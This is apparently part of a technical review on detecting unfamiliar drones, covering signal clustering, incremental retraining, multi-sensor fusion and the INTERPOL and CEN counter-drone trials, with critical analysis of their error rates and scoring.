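*Few-shot learning* is used when there are few examples of the new type. *Label-Efficient and Lightweight Spectrum Prediction for UAV-Based Spectrum Sensing* defines it as adapting a model to a small labelled "support set" and then testing it on a separate "query set". Five-shot learning uses five labelled examples per class. According to the review, using a small dataset or ordinary fine-tuning doesn't automatically count as few-shot learning.

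### Grouping the rejected signals

DE-FEND, an early system for drone radio signals, combined the classification of known drones with novelty detection and clustering (Basak, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023, *Autoencoder based framework for drone RF signal classification and novelty detection*). It was built around an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder can learn from unlabelled recordings because the input is also the target. With labels for 10% of its samples, DE-FEND classified known signals with 97.4% accuracy. It detected all novel signals at a false-alarm rate of 1.04%.

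These figures don't measure how well the classifier works after it has learned a new drone. At one decision a second, the 1.04% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 37 signals an hour as new, more than a person could check at two minutes each. Clustering similar signals could reduce that work by letting the person check them in groups.

Liu and colleagues extended the process from rejection to retraining. Their system stores the embedding of each signal that lies too far from every known type. Once it has enough embeddings, it rescales them and applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most, up to 64.

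The system then groups the embeddings in two ways. K-means places *k* centres, assigns each signal to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its signals, and repeats. The alternative is to fit a Gaussian mixture with *k* bell-shaped clusters. Neither method determines how many groups there should be, so the system tries a range of values for *k* and calculates a composite score for each:

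$$Q=0.4S+0.3C+\frac{0.2}{1+D}+0.1V .$$

*S* is the silhouette score, which compares a signal's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If those distances are 2 and 5, the signal's silhouette is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. *C* is a thousandth of the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance inside them. *D* is the Davies-Bouldin index, which the formula inverts because it is high when neighbouring clusters are wide and close together. *V* is the share of the variance that the clusters explain.

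The system also looks for the "elbow", the value of *k* beyond which adding clusters does little to reduce the spread within clusters. It uses the elbow value if its composite score is at least 90% of the best score, and otherwise uses the value with the best score.

| Measure | K-means | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.444 | 0.388 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 1,399.6 | 1,222.7 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.947 | 1.234 |
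| Explained variance | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| Composite score | 0.770 | 0.682 |
| Purity | 92.1% | 90.6% |

K-means performed best on the six withheld drone types, with a purity of about 92%. *Purity* is the share of signals that belong to the most common true type in their cluster, so about 8% of signals were in a cluster where another type was more common.

The composite score may not work as well at a working site. The Calinski-Harabasz term contributed 0.42 of the highest score, 0.77, and it grows with the number of signals. With a tenth as many signals, the same clusters would get only about 0.04 from it, so the relative contribution of the four terms depends on how many signals are in the buffer. Three of the terms are also undefined for a single cluster, so the score can't be used to identify when all the rejected signals come from one new type, as would often happen after an unfamiliar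 aircraft's first visit.

### Clusters and aircraft types

The clusters did not match the aircraft types one to one. One drone dominated two clusters, apparently because of its operating modes, and a second type was split between two others. Liu and colleagues attribute the second split to differences in the radio channel or surroundings, and suggest clustering that accounts for operating modes and changes in conditions.

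Splitting one type into two library entries is a fairly mild error because either entry can raise an alarm, though an operator may believe two new types have appeared. Merging two types into one entry is harder to notice. Purity doesn't penalise splitting, since putting every signal in its own cluster would give a purity of 100%.

The next step, a filter, poses a more serious difficulty. The system accepts a cluster as a new type only if its size falls within set limits and its purity exceeds a threshold. Calculating purity requires the true type of each signal, which researchers have for a withheld drone but a deployed system lacks. The published procedure doesn't offer a substitute, so the filter as described works only in experiments.

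A person could estimate each cluster's purity by checking a random sample of its signals. If all 20 signals in a sample came from one type, that would support a purity of at least 86% with 95% confidence. But the person would need evidence other than the radio signal, such as video or a recovered aircraft, to identify the type.

The buffer at a site would also be messier than the one in this test, where Liu and colleagues present the clusters as signals from the six withheld types. At Gao and colleagues' error rates, most "unknown" labels would be wrong where unfamiliar aircraft are rare, so some clusters might consist mostly of familiar drones recorded in noisy conditions. The choice of input also affects clustering. In an earlier thesis on drone radio signals, Swinney found that clustering was more accurate but slower with features from a pretrained image network than with raw images.

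### Retraining with five stored examples

In the last step, Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier on up to 60 samples of each new type, plus 0, 5 or 10 stored samples of each of the 18 old types.

| Stored examples per old type | Training samples | Accuracy on old types | Accuracy on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 450 | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 540 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

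Without replay, the classifier could no longer recognize any of the old types, as the derivative above suggests. Replaying five examples of each, 90 in all, was enough to prevent this.

That result is impressive for 90 examples, but the test was probably easier than updating a detector in practice. The training sets are listed as rows of 512 numbers, which suggests that the researchers retrained on embeddings rather than spectrograms. If so, the part of the network that produces embeddings may not have changed, and it had already learned from the full recordings of the old types. The researchers also added all the new types in one update. They plan to test adding types one after another, which could cause small losses to accumulate. They also want to reduce the system's dependence on replay by freezing part of the network or limiting changes to its weights.

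The 98% accuracy on new types also doesn't measure how well the whole process works. The 360 new samples correspond to six classes of 60, which matches the true number of withheld types. If the samples were labeled by true type, the test left out the errors made in clustering. If they were labeled by cluster, the 98% partly measures how well the classifier reproduced those errors. A test of the whole process would compare each final prediction with the aircraft that sent the signal.

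### When 300 stored images are not enough

Replay was much less successful in a thermal camera detector. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained one detector on the Anti-UAV-RGBT, Anti-UAV410 and CST Anti-UAV libraries in turn. The only class was "drone", so the experiment tested adaptation to new conditions rather than new types. The table gives the detector's mean average precision on the first library after each stage.

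| Size of drone in the image | After library 1 | After library 2 | After library 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 256 pixels | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 256 to 1,024 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| 4,096 or more | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| All | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

In the second stage, the researchers used *distillation*, which keeps a frozen copy of the old network and penalises the new one for producing different outputs. The detector retained 95% of its original score. They didn't run that stage without distillation, so the similarity between the first two libraries may partly explain the small loss. In the third stage, they used no protection against forgetting, and the detector lost 90% of its original score.

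Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the detector lost its ability to detect large drones because CST contains none, so nothing in the training maintained it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score for drones of 256 to 1,024 pixels also fell by 90%, even though they make up about 12% of CST's images. The weights changed less in the third stage than in the second, so the amount a network's weights change is a poor indicator of how much it has forgotten.

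Storing 300 images from the first library, 75 for each size of drone, roughly halved the loss. The score was 0.451 when the images were picked at random within each size group and 0.362 when they were picked for being typical of their group. Each method had one short run, so the difference doesn't establish that random selection is better.

The detector also gained little from the added training, scoring only 0.083 on CST without replay and 0.064 with it. Lenhard and colleagues' detectors scored at least 0.648 on the same library, though under a more lenient overlap rule. Nguyen and colleagues' results are good evidence that forgetting can be severe, but a detector better suited to tiny drones might face a different trade-off between learning new types and forgetting old ones.

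*Learning on the Fly* (2026) compared three replay methods for adding object classes to a camera detector, using a small YOLO model and 14,400 indoor frames of drones and ground vehicles. Replay worked under tight storage limits, but in scenes with several classes the network's attention shifted between them, and it located drones less precisely.

### Updating without old recordings

Some operators can't store examples for replay. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's guide, counter-drone systems typically process raw radio signals in real time and then discard them, partly to protect privacy.

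One way to avoid storing old recordings is to store a statistical summary of each class instead. *Study of Class-Incremental Radio Frequency Fingerprint Recognition Without Storing Exemplars* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ADS-B transmitters, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The researchers trained a network on 2,175 transmitters, froze most of it, and then added batches from a separate set of 669. They fitted a two-part Gaussian mixture to the embeddings of each class. In later updates, they drew artificial embeddings from these mixtures and replayed them in place of recordings.

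Each class's summary takes about 2 kilobytes. In the researchers' comparisons, this method was more accurate than several others, including ones that kept 2,000 recordings, although its accuracy still tended to fall as classes were added. The method requires the network to stay frozen, because the summaries describe its embeddings and would no longer fit if its weights changed. A drone detector trained on a few dozen types may not have embeddings general enough to leave fixed.

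Jiang and colleagues knew which transmitter had sent each new signal. *Source-Free Open-World RF Fingerprint Identification* addresses the harder case where the old data is gone and the new signals have no labels, and describes a severe conflict between retaining old classes and discovering new ones. *Open-world Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification via Augmented Semi-supervised Learning* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also combines recognizing known and unknown transmitters with measures against forgetting. Both studies concern individual devices, which usually differ less than two drone models do, but their results don't transfer directly to new aircraft types.

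A familiar drone's signal can also drift enough to require an update. Meng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Broad Learning-Driven Cross-Time-Domain Incremental UAV Individual Identification*, identified individual drones from recordings made days to weeks apart. They used replay and updated the final classifier by solving a matrix equation instead of repeating gradient training. Accuracy exceeded 90% on both the original and later recordings, over 20% better than the comparison methods.

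### Learning from a handful of examples

A *prototype* classifier can add a new type without retraining. Engineers average the embeddings of a few labelled examples of the new type to get its prototype, and the classifier assigns each later signal to the type with the nearest prototype. No weights change, so the old types' embeddings stay the same. However, if the new prototype is too close to an old type's embeddings, the classifier can mistake signals from the old type for the new one.

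Zhao and colleagues tested prototypes on seven DJI M100 drones of identical design. They trained a network on signals recorded 6 and 9 feet from the receiver, then tested it at those distances in a later session and at 12 and 15 feet. An ordinary network averaged 60.5% accuracy over the ten new conditions. Prototypes made from five examples per drone raised this to 64.2%. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to 72.2%, and adding noisy copies of them raised it to 74.7%. In the hardest condition, accuracy rose from 33% to 56%.

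The ordinary network received none of the five examples, so part of the gain comes from having data from the new conditions, not from the method. The examples also came from the same distance and session as the test signals. A site would need new labelled examples whenever conditions changed, even for these seven familiar aircraft. Going from one example to three helped substantially, but going from seven to ten added little.

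Generating extra samples is another response to scarce recordings. *One-shot Generative Distribution Matching for Augmented RF-based UAV Identification* (2023) found that generators that can learn from a single example improved drone classification more than two conventional generators did when data was limited. *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* generates artificial flight paths and calls the task "few-shot", but its purpose is to separate drones from birds, not to add new types. Generated samples can provide variations on an example, but a single recording of a hovering drone provides little basis for imitating the signal it sends while navigating.

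### Wrong entries and slow confirmation

Automatic updating can make a temporary mistake permanent. *Drone Detection and Classification using Artificial Intelligence based RF Sensing* notes that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth operate in the same bands as many drones and use similar modulation. A new router near the receiver might produce a large, compact cluster of unfamiliar signals, perhaps more compact than a moving drone's. A good silhouette score would show only that the signals resemble one another. If the system then added the cluster as a drone type, the router would cause confident false alarms from then on. Liu and colleagues' upper limit on cluster size might exclude a router that transmits all day, but it might also exclude a drone that visits often.

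The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If an operator dismisses an unfamiliar drone as interference and the system learns that label, it will no longer report later flights, even as unknowns.

Human confirmation guards against both errors but brings back the delay. To reduce that delay, MyDefence lets customers make their own entries. Barton describes the company's Custom Drone Library as a package of recording hardware, software and training that allows a customer's engineers to analyse a signature within hours and share it with other units. But an entry made that quickly may cover only one height, range or bandwidth, and so match only some of the aircraft's later flights. If the entry is mislabelled, sharing it also spreads the mistake to other units.

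DroneShield, another manufacturer, stores an unfamiliar signal without identifying it. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that its RfAI-3 software creates a signature for an unmatched emission, shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment, and can use it as a reference if similar activity returns. An operator could then learn that an unknown signal has returned before anyone has established whether it comes from a drone. These are product descriptions, not test results, but separating provisional entries from confirmed ones is a sensible way to limit the damage from a wrong label.

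Engineers can also test each updated network on a fixed set of recordings of previously learned aircraft types before it replaces the old network. The set should also include plenty of recordings without drones, because each new drone class is another label the network can wrongly assign to background signals, and accuracy on old and new aircraft types doesn't measure the risk of these false alarms.

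## Trials and reviews of systems that combine several sensors

Combining different kinds of sensors is one of the few remedies that can work before anyone has recorded a new aircraft and added it to the signature library. An unfamiliar radio link doesn't change how a drone's rotors sound or how its outline looks on camera, so a microphone or camera may detect a drone that a radio sensor misses. How much the combination helps depends mainly on how often the sensors miss the same drones.

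### How often two sensors miss the same drone

Suppose two sensors each miss 30% of drones, and the system raises an alarm when either one does. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the other no more likely, the system misses 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of drones. If both sensors miss exactly the same drones, the system still misses 30% and the second sensor adds nothing. Between these extremes,

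$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the system misses 19.5%.

Raising an alarm when either sensor reports a drone also increases false alarms. If each sensor has a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1.99%. At one decision a second, that is about 72 false alarms an hour instead of 36. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, engineers would have to set each sensor's rate to about 0.5%, and the stricter thresholds would make each sensor miss more than 30% of drones. Part of the drop in missed drones from 30% to 9% therefore comes from accepting more false alarms.

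Other rules give a different balance between missed drones and false positives. The table assumes that each sensor misses 30% of drones and has a 1% false-positive rate, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| The system raises an alarm when | Drones missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor does | 30% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 9% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors do | 51% | 0.01% |
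| At least two of three sensors do | 21.6% | 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error, but it needs two sensors to recognise the aircraft, which weakens protection against a drone that is new to most of them. Its low false-alarm rate also depends on the sensors producing false alarms independently, and a single bird can trigger both a radar and a camera.

Unfamiliar aircraft can cause sensors to miss the same flights even when nothing links the sensors directly. If each of two sensors misses 10% of familiar drones and 90% of unfamiliar ones, and a quarter of all flights are unfamiliar to both, each sensor misses 30% of flights overall. Both sensors miss 1% of the familiar flights and 81% of the unfamiliar ones, or 21% of all flights, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. When an aircraft is unfamiliar to only one sensor, both miss it just 9% of the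 time. The benefit of combining sensors therefore depends on whether the aircraft is new in one respect or in several, which can't be determined from an overall miss rate.

The drone also has to be within range of both sensors. Reuter and colleagues' acoustic detector flagged almost nothing beyond 200 metres. *Why Detecting Small Drones Is Harder Than It Seems* (Parker, 2026) describes two experiments in which radars tracked small drones at three and five kilometres. If a system combined such a radar with a similar acoustic detector, only the radar would work over most of the system's range.

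### Early and late fusion

*Fusion* is the step that combines the sensors' information. In *early fusion*, one network receives data from all the sensors, or features calculated from that data, and makes a single decision. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own network, and the system combines only the networks' final scores.

*TRIDENT*, the system that joins sound, video and radio, uses a weighted average for late fusion:

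$$y=\alpha\,y_{\text{sound}}+\beta\,y_{\text{video}}+\gamma\,y_{\text{radio}},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1 .$$

Each *y* on the right is one network's score for "drone", and training sets the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. Weights that suit the drones in the library can be wrong for an aircraft outside it. Suppose radio was the most accurate sensor on known drones, so training gave it a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. An aircraft with an unfamiliar radio link might score 0.1 on radio, 0.9 on video and 0.5 on sound. The weighted average is 0.34, below a threshold of 0.5, so the system raises no alarm. A rule that alarms when any one sensor's score exceeds that threshold would detect the aircraft from its video score.

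*TRIDENT*'s other method, a gated multimodal unit, works between early and late fusion. It takes the features *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ from just before the last layer of each network and calculates

$$g=\sigma\left(W[x_1,x_2,x_3]+b\right),\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i\odot\tanh(W_ix_i+b_i).$$

The function *σ* keeps every gate in *g* between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The system calculates new gates for every input, so it can give less weight to the microphone when a lorry passes and more when the street is quiet. But it learns how much weight to give each sensor from recordings of known drones, so it isn't trained to give the radio network less weight when the radio signal is unfamiliar.

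Fusing features can also make new combinations of familiar features a problem. The network may never have been trained on a custom-built airframe with a common commercial radio, even if its training data included similar airframes and the same radio separately. Late fusion avoids this problem and lets engineers train most of the system on separate libraries for each sensor. A network that fuses features needs recordings of the same drone made by all the sensors at the same time, which are scarcer. de Macedo, Caetano and da Costa (2025), in *Drone detection in airport environments*, also point to the cost and difficulty of integrating and synchronising several sensors, though they regard the combination as more comprehensive than any single sensor.

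### *TRIDENT*'s test with two drones

*TRIDENT* uses recordings of drones made in a stadium and in a busy urban area about three kilometres from an airport, in daylight and at sunset. The drones hovered, flew straight lines and turned sharply, up to 30 metres high and up to 50 metres away, sometimes behind trees or walls. The system makes a decision every quarter of a second from an audio clip, seven video frames and one radio spectrogram.

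The test set has 1,320 of these samples, and 840 of them contain a drone, so a system that flagged everything would be 63.6% accurate. The developers trained the networks only on the original recordings, then tested them on unaltered samples and on copies with heavy noise added to the data from all three sensors at once.

| System | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, heavy noise | Drones flagged, heavy noise | False-positive rate, heavy noise |
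|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90.0% | 63.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Video | 97.0% | 64.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Radio | 98.4% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| Video and radio, late fusion | 97.0% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% |
| Sound and radio, gated | 97.1% | 80.5% | 75.7% | 11.0% |
| All three, late fusion | 96.9% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 3.1% |
| All three, gated | 97.0% | 75.5% | 100% | 67.3% |

On unaltered recordings, adding other sensors to the radio did not improve accuracy. The radio network missed 10 drone samples and raised 11 false alarms, while late fusion of all three sensors missed none but raised 41. An operator most concerned about missed drones might still prefer fusion, but at four decisions a second, 41 false alarms in 480 drone-free samples would amount to over 1,200 an hour.

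Fusion made a much larger difference under heavy noise. No single sensor was of practical use, since each flagged most or all of the drone-free samples. Late fusion of all three still found three-quarters of the drone samples, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. At that rate, the system would still produce about 450 false alarms an hour unless it merged repeated alarms.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from having a third source of information. The best three-sensor version used a larger sound network than the one in the table's first row. Alone, that network flagged every sample, even without added noise. Adding it to video and radio raised the share of drones flagged from 57.6% to 75.5%, but also doubled the false-positive rate. If its score barely changed from sample to sample, adding it would have worked much like lowering the threshold for the other two sensors.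 Comparing the two systems at the same false-positive rate would settle the question.

The single-sensor detectors may also have done unusually badly because none was trained on noisy recordings. Mixing noise into the training data raised the F1 score of Vilhurin and colleagues' acoustic detector by nearly 16 points, so doing the same here might have narrowed the gap between one sensor and three. The developers tried two networks for each sensor and two fusion methods, giving 16 possible three-sensor systems. If they picked the best ones by their test scores, those scores are somewhat too high.

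Even the fused system's performance depended on its surroundings. With heavy noise, late fusion of all three sensors flagged 78.8% of drone samples in the stadium and 61.3% in the urban area. It also flagged 89.2% at sunset and 57.2% in daylight, a difference the developers attribute to daytime glare and shadows.

The NT in the system's name stands for "New Targets", but the test included no new type of drone. Every drone in the recordings was a DJI Mini 2 or a DJI Mini 3 Pro, two small quadcopters from the same maker, and the developers don't report withholding either from training. They acknowledge that adding other types, particularly larger ones, might help the system generalise. The results therefore show how the system handles noise and familiar aircraft. In the only test of any part of the system on quite different drones, its sound network found just 15% of the small drones in the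 front-line recordings.

As a first check, the developers could use their existing data to train on one Mini, test on the other, and count how often each pair of sensors missed the same samples. A bad result would be informative, but a good one would be weak evidence about custom-built aircraft because the two models come from one product family.

### Reviews of the published studies

Wider research supports using more than one sensor. In the *International Journal of Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Stephanie Johnson, Hunter Moore and Michael Porter reviewed 33 studies of five sensing technologies. As Parker reports, they found that no single technology performs reliably in all degraded conditions. They also note that obstacles and reflected signals in the field can reduce performance well below what controlled trials suggest.

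This finding is a good reason not to rely on one sensor, but it doesn't establish how well a combination works. Fog impairs a camera but leaves a microphone largely unaffected, so pairing them is useful in fog. A building between the drone and the site, however, can impair a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver at once. To estimate the benefit of combining sensors, researchers need to know how often they fail together, which can't be determined from studies that test each technology separately.

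Degraded conditions are also a different problem from unfamiliar aircraft. Some of the reasoning applies to both problems, because sensors that measure different physical properties are less likely to share either weakness. But if developers train a camera and a radio receiver on the same ten commercial models, the two libraries will have overlapping gaps even though the sensors measure different properties.

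The number of studies is small for such a broad subject. A second systematic review, *Airport Ground-Based Aerial Object Surveillance Technologies for Enhanced Safety* (2025), covers 36 studies of airport surveillance. Some studies may appear in both reviews, so together they may cover fewer than 69 distinct studies.

### INTERPOL's exercise at a working airport

Trials of complete products avoid some of the weaknesses of research datasets, because the organisers choose the flights and the suppliers can't tune their systems to the test recordings. In September 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian Police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's main airport while it remained open (INTERPOL, 2022). Observers watched each operator's screen, and analysts compared the display with the drone's flight log.

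Each detection test had a maximum score of 455 points. A system received 50 points for detecting the drone, 50 for an accurate position, and up to 155 for details such as speed, height, model and the pilot's location. It started with the other 200, from which the organisers deducted points for slow detection. They also deducted three points for each false alarm. Detecting the drone once therefore more than offset 16 false alarms, even though INTERPOL remarks that a false alarm could be comparable to the threat from a real drone. The scores thus reflect how much useful information a system displayed more than its miss and false-alarm rates.

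INTERPOL gives average scores of 253 for passive systems, such as radio receivers, 249 for multi-sensor systems, and 223 for active systems, which were mostly radars. The last figure appears to be a mistake, because the lowest individual average among the four active systems was 263. The published figure is their total divided by 15 tests, but the detailed results list only 11. Dividing by 11 gives 304, which moves active systems from last place to first. The average for multi-sensor systems also leaves out a test in which one system never found the drone. Counting that test lowers the average to 237.

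The combined systems did not do better on either version of the scores. The five suppliers that entered both the passive and the multi-sensor tests had a mean score of about 259 with passive sensors and 255 with several sensors. Three of them did better in the multi-sensor test and two did worse.

The tests were too limited and too different from one another to show that extra sensors are useless. The passive tests used three DJI models in dry weather, while rain limited the active and multi-sensor tests to one, the DJI Matrice 210. The flight paths also differed, and most systems had only three scored flights in each test. Some of the detailed score sheets repeat entries from others, so readers can't fully check the totals. Still, systems with more sensors did not always score higher, even with a large and common drone.

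INTERPOL's tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar aircraft. INTERPOL deliberately left out rare drones and told suppliers to expect common commercial models. It states that popular makers' drones were more likely to be detected, because radio systems hold their signatures, and that custom-built or modified aircraft might have changed the results. This warning is plausible, but the published scores can't confirm it because the descriptions of the scored detection tests list only DJI aircraft.

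In July 2021, the Norwegian Police monitored the airport with several detection systems and recorded 32 unauthorised drones on 125 flights. The organisers chose common drones for the test after comparing these records with an international incident database. However, a survey made with detectors counts only the drones that those detectors can find. If some unfamiliar aircraft went undetected, they would seem rarer than they were, and a test based on the survey would leave them out.

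Other features of the exercise favoured the suppliers. Their own trained staff operated the systems, and the flights followed simple paths without evasive manoeuvres. But the suppliers had only nine hours to install and adjust their equipment, and many wanted longer. With more setup time, a permanent installation might do better than these scores suggest, though it might do worse once ordinary airport staff operate it.

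According to Unmanned Airspace, INTERPOL first presented the results in a closed conference session and gave few details outside it. The later public report includes scores for every system but identifies the systems only by code names, so readers can study the technologies in general but buyers can't look up a specific product.

### A common European test method

Trials are hard to compare when organisers use different drones and scoring rules and test in different weather. The EU-funded COURAGEOUS project developed a shared method, which the European standards committee, CEN, published as *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a workshop agreement rather than an official standard. The method covers ten scenarios, including prisons, airports, stadiums and borders, and the project tested it in Greece, Belgium and Spain.

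Testers using the method record the weather, the background noise and the radio environment. They synchronise the clocks of all the equipment and put satellite trackers on the drones, so they can compare each detection with the drone's true position. They also include periods with no drone, to reveal false alarms, and evaluate individual components as well as the whole system. The component results would allow testers to count how often two sensors missed the same flight.

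For each test drone, the form records size, weight, colour, heat emission, loudness, radio frequency and communication protocol, but not whether the supplier's signature library contains the drone. Two suppliers could therefore face the same aircraft under the same conditions, one with a library entry for it and one without, and the form would not record the difference. The physical measurements can't make up for this omission. For example, the form uses the drone's height times its diameter in place of a measured radar echo, so two aircraft of equal size get the same value even if their echoes differ.

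The CEN method calculates the "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. This share falls as drones become more common, so a trial with many drone flights in a short time will produce a much lower rate than normal operation at the site.

The method lets participants decide whether to publish their results. Its planning template offers public, confidential and restricted options, with "confidential" already ticked. CEN mentions commercial secrets as a possible reason for confidentiality, and users may not want to reveal what their sites require. But if suppliers can keep poor results private, published results will tend to be the good ones. CEN also says the problem evaluators report most often is pressure from stakeholders to misrepresent findings.

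Suppliers' own figures are not a good substitute for trials. CEN found product specifications not fully reliable or comparable, partly because they generally don't state the weather during the maker's tests. Savage (2023), reporting on the Belgian trial, quotes the complaint that "several companies currently claim that their detector sees 90% or 95%". Such a percentage means little without the drone types, the distances and the number of false alarms. A supplier that tests its system only on aircraft in its own library could honestly report such a figure without knowing how the system handles other aircraft.

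Checking a claimed detection rate takes more flights than most trials provide. Three detections in three independent flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Establishing a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence requires 29 flights without a miss, and a rate of at least 95% requires 59. Repeated flights of one drone would establish the rate only for that drone, so testing a claim about unfamiliar aircraft also requires flying many types.

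INTERPOL's *Project Courageous* foresees testing a larger set of commercial systems with the method in the medium to long term. Those tests could also cover unfamiliar aircraft if each supplier gave the organisers a sealed list of the aircraft in its library before the flights. The organisers would then fly listed and unlisted aircraft along the same paths and report detections of each group, both for each sensor and for the combined system. Publishing only the totals for each group would keep the suppliers' lists confidential while still showing how much a second sensor helps when the first has no matching signature.
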